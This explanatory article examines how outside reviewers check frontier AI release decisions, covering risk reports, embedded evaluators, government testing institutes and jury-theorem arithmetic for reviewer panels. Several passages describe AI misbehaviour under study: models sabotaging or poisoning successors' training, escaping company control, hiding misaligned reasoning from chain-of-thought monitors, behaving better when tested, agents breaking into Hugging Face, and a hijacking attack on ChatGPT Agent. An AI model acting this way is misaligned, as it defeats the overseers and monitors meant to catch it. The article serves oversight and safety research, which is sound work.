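# How several independent reviewers can check the release of frontier AI models

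## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is released, and what can outsiders check?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train them, and each developer decides for itself when a model is safe enough to use or sell. A deployment decision is a decision to put a model to use, inside the company or with customers, under stated safeguards. The people who make this decision work for the company that stands to gain from a release. A reviewer is any party that examines the decision but is not part of the team making it: a government regulator, an auditor, an evaluator (an organisation that specialises in testing models), a partner firm or an oversight board.

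### The path of one release

OpenAI's release of its model Astra in September 2026 illustrates the usual sequence, which begins with tests. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, testers give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure what the model can do in areas such as hacking or biology, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying. The developer fixes what it can and tests again. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the test settings.

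The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two: High capability, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability, which could open new ones. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses one threshold if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons of catastrophic potential. These comparisons involve a good deal of judgement, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI first thought that Astra might have Critical capability in cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and concluded in *Path to Astra* that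 it did. The company judged that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

When a model crosses a threshold, the developer turns to its safeguards, which include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who gets access. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold. For a model that reaches its Critical threshold, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

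The developer also writes down why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic calls this document a risk report, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power call such a structured argument a safety case. Anthropic's policy requires the report to describe how a model might cause catastrophe, the test evidence, the safeguards and how well they work, and the remaining risk, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its argument about misaligned models (models with aims that their makers did not intend) on eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The numbering helps outsiders challenge a single claim and see which parts of the argument depend on it.

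The company then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so these roles may change. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose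 similar risks.

A developer's staff may have worked with a model for some time before customers get it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and describes different protections for each: sealed computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse at scale once the public has access. Internal use carries its own danger. Anthropic warns in its policy that a misaligned model with wide access inside an AI company could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

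There is less outside scrutiny at this stage. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, not with every model. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has analysed publicly, it allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis. Staff could therefore rely on such a model for weeks before any outsider reads about its risks. A reviewer who starts only at the public launch has missed the decision to deploy the model internally, and perhaps also an earlier decision about whether to continue training it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

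### What outsiders do, and what power they have

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). These functions enter the sequence at different points.

The first is confirmation, in which the outsider checks the developer's work. At the testing stage, this can mean rerunning the key tests, especially those with results close to a threshold. It can also mean asking whether a test measures the right thing, since a model may answer microbiology questions well and still be no help in building a weapon. Once a risk report exists, the outsider can check whether its conclusions follow from its evidence. The Forum lists common faults in such arguments, including treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. It also warns that a review on paper is limited because documents describe safeguards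 as the designers intended them and may give little idea of how they perform under stress.

Robustness, the second function, requires methods that the developer did not choose. An evaluator may bring its own set of tasks, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The Forum argues that a conclusion deserves more confidence if several parties reach it by different methods. The strength of that argument depends on how much the methods differ.

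The third function is supplementation, in which the developer brings in outside expertise that it lacks, for instance by asking biosecurity specialists to design a test for internal use. This may well improve the decision, but the specialists are producing evidence for the developer, which someone else still has to check.

The Forum insists that outside assessments complement internal processes rather than replace them. An association of developers could be expected to take that view, but there are also practical reasons for it. Internal teams know their systems far better, and few outside organisations can do the work. Time also limits outside assessments. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra before its release but got four. The evaluators' own voluntary standard describes at least 20 as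 often necessary.

A reviewer can have up to four powers: to see evidence, to advise, to publish, and to delay or block a release. They can have some without the others, and which ones they have determines what their findings can change.

*Seeing evidence* can mean anything from questioning a finished model for a few days to serving as an embedded evaluator, an outside reviewer who works on the developer's premises and systems with access to non-public information. OpenAI's outside assessors may get source code, training data and unfinished versions of a model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits their access but fits their authority less well,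 because a bank examiner represents a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while an embedded evaluator is there by agreement.

*Advice* is most useful before the decision. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers who recommend ways to reduce risk, but they formally receive the risk report only after the chief executive has approved it. It reaches them within a week of its submission to the board and the trust, and they have 30 days to comment. Anthropic usually seeks some informal outside feedback earlier, and says it will try to start the full review sooner.

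A reviewer with the right to publish can go public if the developer ignores its advice. Anthropic grants this right separately from access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators. Only those in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish, though it can still demand narrow redactions from those in the upper two.

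Drug regulators can *delay or block* a product, because a company may not sell a new drug until they approve it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what evaluators of AI models need. According to Infobae, the full list is expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. It does not include the power to hold up a release. Yet Anthropic also writes in its scaling policy that the best arrangement for the industry is probably for third parties to determine whether a developer's safety argument is adequate.

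### What makes a verdict right or wrong

Reviewers can judge a release only if their decision can be right or wrong. The mathematics of group judgement began with juries, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states that all of it depends on decisions being correct or incorrect by a standard outside the voting itself. That standard is easy to state for a trial, where a conviction is correct if the defendant committed the crime.

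Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce risk to zero, only make it very small. So "safe" has to mean "below some limit", and somebody has to set that limit. A release is then acceptable if its risk, under the stated safeguards, falls below the limit. The outcome of a release doesn't settle whether it was acceptable. Most people would call a release with a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe unacceptable, even though it would go well 99 times in 100.

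Developers' policies leave the limit vague. Neither "sufficiently minimize" nor the "strong argument" for safety that Anthropic asks for in its recommendations to the industry includes a number. Anthropic acknowledges that one party's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It also uses two measures that can lead to opposite conclusions: absolute risk, the danger that remains after safeguards, and marginal risk, the danger the model adds to a world where competitors' models are already dangerous.

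Reviewers can therefore disagree about how much risk is acceptable or about how large the risk is. Suppose two reviewers put the chance of a mass-casualty event from a release at 1 in 10,000. One accepts any risk below 1 in 1,000, and the other accepts nothing above 1 in 100,000. They will vote differently, though neither is mistaken about the model. Now suppose both accept the limit of 1 in 1,000, but one has overlooked a way around the safeguards that raises the true risk to 1 in 100. Colleagues who found it can correct that reviewer's mistake or outvote them.

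Adding reviewers can reduce error only when the disagreement is about facts. When reviewers disagree about how much risk to allow, adding more of them shows which limit is more popular on the panel. A vote may still be a fair way to choose a limit, much as a legislature chooses a speed limit, but the panel is then setting the standard rather than checking a model against it. There may be a true answer about how much risk is tolerable, which reviewers could get wrong, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the idea that values can be correct as more controversial than the idea that beliefs can. Even if values can be correct, a reader would still need a reason to think that people skilled at testing models are also skilled at weighing lives against benefits.

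Real disputes usually mix questions of fact with questions about the standard. For example, reviewers may disagree about whether a competitor will release an equally dangerous model next month, which is a question of fact, and about whether that would excuse releasing this one. A panel that collects only votes to approve or reject cannot tell which kind of question divided its members.

### Competence, errors and independence

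With the limit fixed, a reviewer can err by approving an unacceptable release (a false approval) or by refusing an acceptable one (a false rejection). Competence is the probability that a reviewer judges a case correctly. It often has to be given as two figures, one for acceptable releases and one for unacceptable ones, because a reviewer may be right more often about one kind than the other. For example, a driving examiner who passes everybody is always right about safe drivers and always wrong about dangerous ones.

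An approval rule combines several reviewers' verdicts into one decision. Under a "k of n" rule, a release goes ahead if at least k of the n reviewers approve it. With five reviewers, a 3-of-5 rule requires a simple majority, and a 5-of-5 rule gives each reviewer a veto.

"Independent" has two meanings in this field. A reviewer is independent of an AI developer if the reviewer's income, appointment and freedom to publish do not depend on that company. A house surveyor whom the seller picks and pays lacks this kind of independence. The second meaning is statistical. Reviewers' errors are independent if, in a given kind of case, one reviewer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Suppose a house buyer hires two surveyors who are independent of the seller, but both use the same model of damp meter, which gives false readings in old stone walls. They will miss the same damp, so their errors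 are not independent. Keeping the surveyors apart would not help, because both would still get the same false readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes the same point about secret ballots, which stop voters from influencing one another but do not change the evidence and methods they share.

Suppose, then, that five reviewers examine every release, that they all apply the same limit, and that one release in ten is unacceptable. Each reviewer judges correctly with probability 0.8, whether the release is acceptable or not. These figures are stipulations that keep the arithmetic simple, not measurements of any real evaluator. Over 1,000 releases, one such reviewer working alone would on average produce these verdicts:

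| | Approves | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 acceptable releases | 720 | 180 false rejections |
| 100 unacceptable releases | 20 false approvals | 80 |

The reviewer approves 740 releases, of which 20 (2.7%) are unacceptable, and rejects 260, of which 180 are acceptable. A single rejection is therefore more likely to be wrong than right, because acceptable releases are so much more common. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 900 times in 1,000, compared with 800 for this reviewer, but would stop none of the 100 unacceptable releases.

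We can't tell from these figures whether the five reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they do, the chance that a given pair both approve an unacceptable release is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they always err together, the chance is 20%, the same as with one reviewer.

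## Who reviews these decisions now, and can any of them stop a release?

Unlike the five reviewers in the example, who all examine and vote on the same releases, actual reviewers of frontier models work under separate agreements, look at different things at different stages, and usually have no vote. Their arrangements can be compared on five points: what the reviewer examines, what access it has, who picks the staff, what the reviewer may publish, and whether it can delay or block a release. Almost none can delay or block a release. The clearest exception is a joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI, but Microsoft once tested an unreleased model on the public without waiting for the board's approval.

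### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit evaluator that has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. It began in 2025 with a pilot review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report covers nine routes to sabotage, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, can't reliably cover its tracks while attempting them, and is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next.

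METR relied mostly on documents and interviews. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft review by Anthropic's own stress-testing team, sample data from earlier alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on. It then asked follow-up questions in writing and in calls with staff, such as how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

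METR judged the evidence and the reasoning for each claim separately, and ranked every fault by whether it would change the report's conclusion. It found none that would. Its main disagreement was about the chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. A misaligned model might act on its goal without writing it down, so a person reading the chain of thought could see nothing wrong. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning and thought Anthropic's tests might not reveal it. But it thought such reasoning was unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

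METR's review changed the report. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of METR's objections (a few of the remaining issues were new). METR also compared the public version of the report with the full one and said publicly whether the cuts were fair. Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred, so METR could assure readers that nothing was missing elsewhere. The only cuts that mattered to METR's conclusions were details of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, and of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was entitled to keep these details private but asked it to summarise them, and the published report includes more detail about them as a result.

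In March 2026 METR reviewed the sabotage report for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again had the unredacted text and again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. This time METR was less satisfied with the argument, and found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most about evaluation awareness, because a model that can tell it is being tested may behave better in tests than in use. METR also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

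METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. It was sensible to consider that evidence when judging the model, but doing so makes the review weaker support for the decision to release it, because a reviewer deciding before the release would not have had that evidence.

A third review followed in May, when METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February risk report on models automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For both 2026 reports, METR published one review of the text it first received and another of Anthropic's revision, and described the differences in an appendix, so outsiders can see what Anthropic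 changed after criticism.

On the five facts, these reviews score well for publication and fairly well for access, and METR's own people did the work. A review of a document about a model that customers already use cannot delay the release, but it can affect the safeguards, the next report and perhaps the next decision.

### Testing models before release

OpenAI has allowed outside organisations to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company listed the testers of its model o3: the US and UK government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs, and Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend. They received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch.

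Under the terms described in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), testers by default get a model that is ready for the public, and they get more access if the question requires it. For GPT-5, organisations that tested for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking could use versions with and without safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer reveals little about what it knows. Others could read the model's chain of thought, which may show signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

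Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to check its methods instead. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it retrained the model for harmful uses to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment to repeat that experiment. OpenAI gave assessors its methods and results over several weeks and asked for recommendations. It changed the retraining process in response to some of them and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

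Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published require its written approval before a tester publishes anything, and they make the outputs of unreleased models confidential. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers have published reports after such a check. Still, before a launch, when a warning could affect the release, a tester who concluded that the model was too dangerous could tell OpenAI but would need permission to tell anyone else.

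A tester can also decline to give a verdict. According to the list of pre-release assessments in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic released the model without one. The missing verdict had no formal effect because no rule required a set number of approvals. Under such a rule, it would have counted as a missing approval.

Even a tester with better terms would miss a lot by testing only a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two reasons besides the dangers of internal use. First, many risks depend as much on the controls around the model as on the model itself; for example, it matters whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use it. Second, models may detect that they are being tested.

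METR tried to fill part of this gap in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report says otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions. The assessment covered a fixed month, from mid-February to mid-March, whether or not a company was preparing a release. That suits risks from internal use, which don't begin on a launch date, but it also means that the companies weren't waiting for the result before making any particular decision.

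### The Hugging Face investigation and the September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. There were too many records for three people to read in that time, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

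The investigators published their findings, including that admission. But this kind of investigation takes place after the event, and it could influence what OpenAI did with its next model only if the company chose to act on the findings.

At about the same time, METR and Redwood were examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, and the devices they used never left the building. They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed these in the safeguards it relies on, but the researchers have not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary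 made public. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had been able to do so for the Anthropic pilot a year earlier, so in this case deeper access came with a weaker right to publish. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

In September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for his company on 12 September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Anthropic gave METR this access from October, under the tiers of publication rights described above. METR can therefore see far more than it could when it reviewed risk reports. Its findings may change Anthropic's decision about a release, but the arrangement does not give METR a veto.

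### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It had signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a lab that analyses models' internal workings). OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the US president and several developers. The table sets out the four assignments as the assessors, OpenAI and press reports describe them.

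| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
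| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected tests and safety documents | One report, after redaction, with results for released models only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings as the work proceeds |

Unlike the other assignments, Goodfire's is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to find and fix faults in training. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, it is supplementation rather than confirmation.

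Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. The last claim matters to the others because a clean record in tests and internal use would be much weaker evidence if a model could plan subversion without leaving any trace in its reasoning.

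METR can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to run, as long as it keeps to the selected training run and the agreed access. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had said that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has.

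OpenAI has a say in which outside reviewers come in and which employees they may talk to. It must approve Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In Apollo's pilot, OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees from reporting something that managers want kept quiet.

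OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical feasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

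*Employees' statements.* Apollo may publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one of the company's monitors was switched off for a week. Apollo may publish this if the logs it can see confirm it. Otherwise, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it in writing. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company control over evidence that is most valuable when the written record is incomplete.

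*Publication.* OpenAI may ask for the removal of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work in public as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report and can say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish any results about such models, so the public would not learn from the report if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had failed badly on one.

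There are no reports that any of the four can delay or block a release. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives, and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a board oversight committee at the OpenAI Foundation that Transluce describes as independent. Transluce can also go to the committee directly, and the committee will receive the full, unredacted findings. OpenAI stated in 2024 that the committee has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, so an assessor who found something serious could get a release delayed by persuading the committee. For models used only internally, about which Transluce can publish nothing, the committee is also the only body above management that is certain to see the results.

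### Has OpenAI kept its pledge?

The terms drew immediate criticism, mainly because Altman had promised "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers conversations with staff important because they show evaluators what they have overlooked.

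Tomek Korbak made a similar complaint. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, before OpenAI dismissed him and two other employees working on safety. The three said afterwards that they were worried the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When OpenAI announced the November terms, Korbak wrote that they confirmed this. He called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but readers can check his central claim about access by comparing the published terms with the pledge.

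OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can use a process to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the safety claims in question.

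The critics are right that the programme falls short of what Altman promised in September. Transluce, which has agreed to the terms, writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. In its reply, OpenAI explains why a first phase might be limited, but not why Altman promised more. Mowshowitz agrees that the programme falls short but still welcomes it, because nobody was forcing OpenAI to take this step and the partners are credible.

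Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, goes further. It argues that a truly independent investigation would not leave OpenAI the final say over much of what is under investigation. This objection is stronger against limits on which models, records and people the assessor can see than against limits on publication. Limits on publication don't change the assessor's judgement, and the committee still receives the full Transluce report. Limits on access may make that judgement wrong, and even the full report can't mention a problem the assessor never heard of. The right to disclose refusals helps only with things the assessor knew to ask for.

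Another limitation is that the engagements are short. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months, and a problem could arise the week after they leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear means of escalation. It proposes starting with the monitoring of internal agents, those agents' security controls and permissions, and model alignment. OpenAI's first phase touches on the first and third. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

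Better access would not determine how much assessors' findings influence a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if companies gave their findings little weight in actual decisions. A company could still release a model against the advice of an assessor with all the privileges of an employee, just as it can overrule its employees.

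### What the government institutes test

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models. They have their own staff, and their work includes national security. Neither has the kind of authority over OpenAI that a drug regulator has over a drug company. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the agreements as voluntary and says CAISI had evaluated the company's models for hacking, chemistry and biology capabilities for more than a year. The US arrangement dates back to 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had promised early access to the company's next model to CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

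A case from July 2025 illustrates what such a body can contribute. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf, and used that access to learn how the system worked. It then attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. It later found that it could get past those protections by combining the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The complete attack succeeded about half the time. It would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

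The case suggests that CAISI is competent, since the discovery took expertise in both ordinary computer security and AI agents. The work helped find and fix flaws, as OpenAI said it would, but the full attack came after customers already had the product. Early access let the government's experts start work before the launch, but it did not require OpenAI to wait for them to finish.

The UK institute also studies what models might do inside the companies that make them. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes simulations in which a model assists safety researchers and the institute observes whether it undermines their research. The institute did part of this work with Anthropic. It published its methods, which lets others look for weaknesses in them. These tests cover internal use, which most pre-release testing misses, but they take place in a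 simulation rather than in the company's own systems.

Under a voluntary agreement, a developer could release a model even if an institute advised against it, or could stop sharing its models before launch. A government has other ways to apply pressure, and a company might hesitate to ignore a warning from an agency linked to the government's security services. But this influence comes from politics and reputation, not from the agreement.

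### Rivals and partner firms

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each company used its own staff and its own alignment and safety tests, and published its results on 27 August. They relaxed some of the models' external safeguards for the tests. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* summarises the findings. Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially in response to attempted misuse. Both companies' models had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at respecting the order of priority among instructions but less good at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safety training. They did especially well or especially badly on tests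 for scheming, depending on the subset of tests.

That last result supports Anthropic's point, reported by VentureBeat, that designing a test scenario involves so many choices that no single research team can explore all the useful ones. Two developers relying on different subsets of OpenAI's scheming tests could have reached opposite conclusions about Claude. Rivals can bring different tests, and they know the technology as well as anyone. But this exercise could not have stopped a release, because it covered models that were already public, and GPT-5 was not yet available to the testers. By the time the results appeared, both companies had released newer models, which they said improved on the ones tested.

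Partner firms have a more direct interest in what a developer releases, because they sell it too. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most valuable work as well as people can. Commercial terms between the two companies depended on the panel's verdict. The panel is a precedent for outside experts giving a verdict that a developer must accept, but its task was to judge whether a system was capable enough to count as AGI, not whether it was safe to release.

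The joint Deployment Safety Board comes closer to having a real veto. Microsoft and OpenAI set it up, with members from both companies, to approve the release of either company's most capable models. On paper, this is the kind of approval rule defined in the previous section, because both companies must agree before either can release a model. The board's members are less independent than METR or a government institute, since both companies profit from releases, but each company can still examine the other's proposed releases.

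The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it. Microsoft at first denied this, but later confirmed that it had run small tests of an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, though it approved them afterwards. The board had the power to refuse, but Microsoft controlled the search engine and could start the test without asking.

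## When is a group of reviewers more accurate than one?

Suppose a developer had to put each release to a vote of outside reviewers and follow the majority. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when such a majority is more reliable than one person. His jury theorem applies to a group that chooses between two options, one of which is correct. If every member has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the members' errors are independent, then the majority is right more often than a single member. For odd-sized groups, which avoid ties, the majority's accuracy keeps rising as the group grows and approaches 100%.

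*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists another premise, that each member must choose exactly one of two options. Real reviewers don't always do this. Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, and another reviewer might want to restrict a model to vetted customers rather than approve or reject it. This may be less of a problem when a decision can be split into two-way choices. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) points out that many procedures for choosing among several options already work this way. A panel could vote on whether anyone should get the model, and then on whether everyone should.

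### Why a majority does better

If each of n reviewers is right with probability p, the probability that a majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, summed over h from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here h is the number of reviewers who are right, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick h reviewers out of n. If three reviewers are each right with probability 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4%, since any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time. For the five reviewers in the example, the same calculation gives 94.2%.

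The theorem holds because additional reviewers correct more wrong verdicts than they reverse right ones. Two reviewers added to the panel of three can change its verdict only if the original three split two to one. In 38.4% of cases, two of the three are right, and there is a 4% chance that both new reviewers are wrong and reverse the verdict. In 9.6% of cases, only one of the three is right, and there is a 64% chance that both new reviewers are right and correct the verdict. The new reviewers therefore make about 1.5% of all verdicts wrong and correct about 6.1%, which raises the panel's accuracy from 89.6% to 94.2%.

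Grofman and colleagues give a general formula for this step. Adding two reviewers of the same competence always raises the group's accuracy if p is above one half and always lowers it if p is below. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a simpler explanation of why accuracy approaches 100%. In a very large group of reviewers who each have a 0.8 probability of being right, close to 80% will be right, and a majority needs only a little over 50%.

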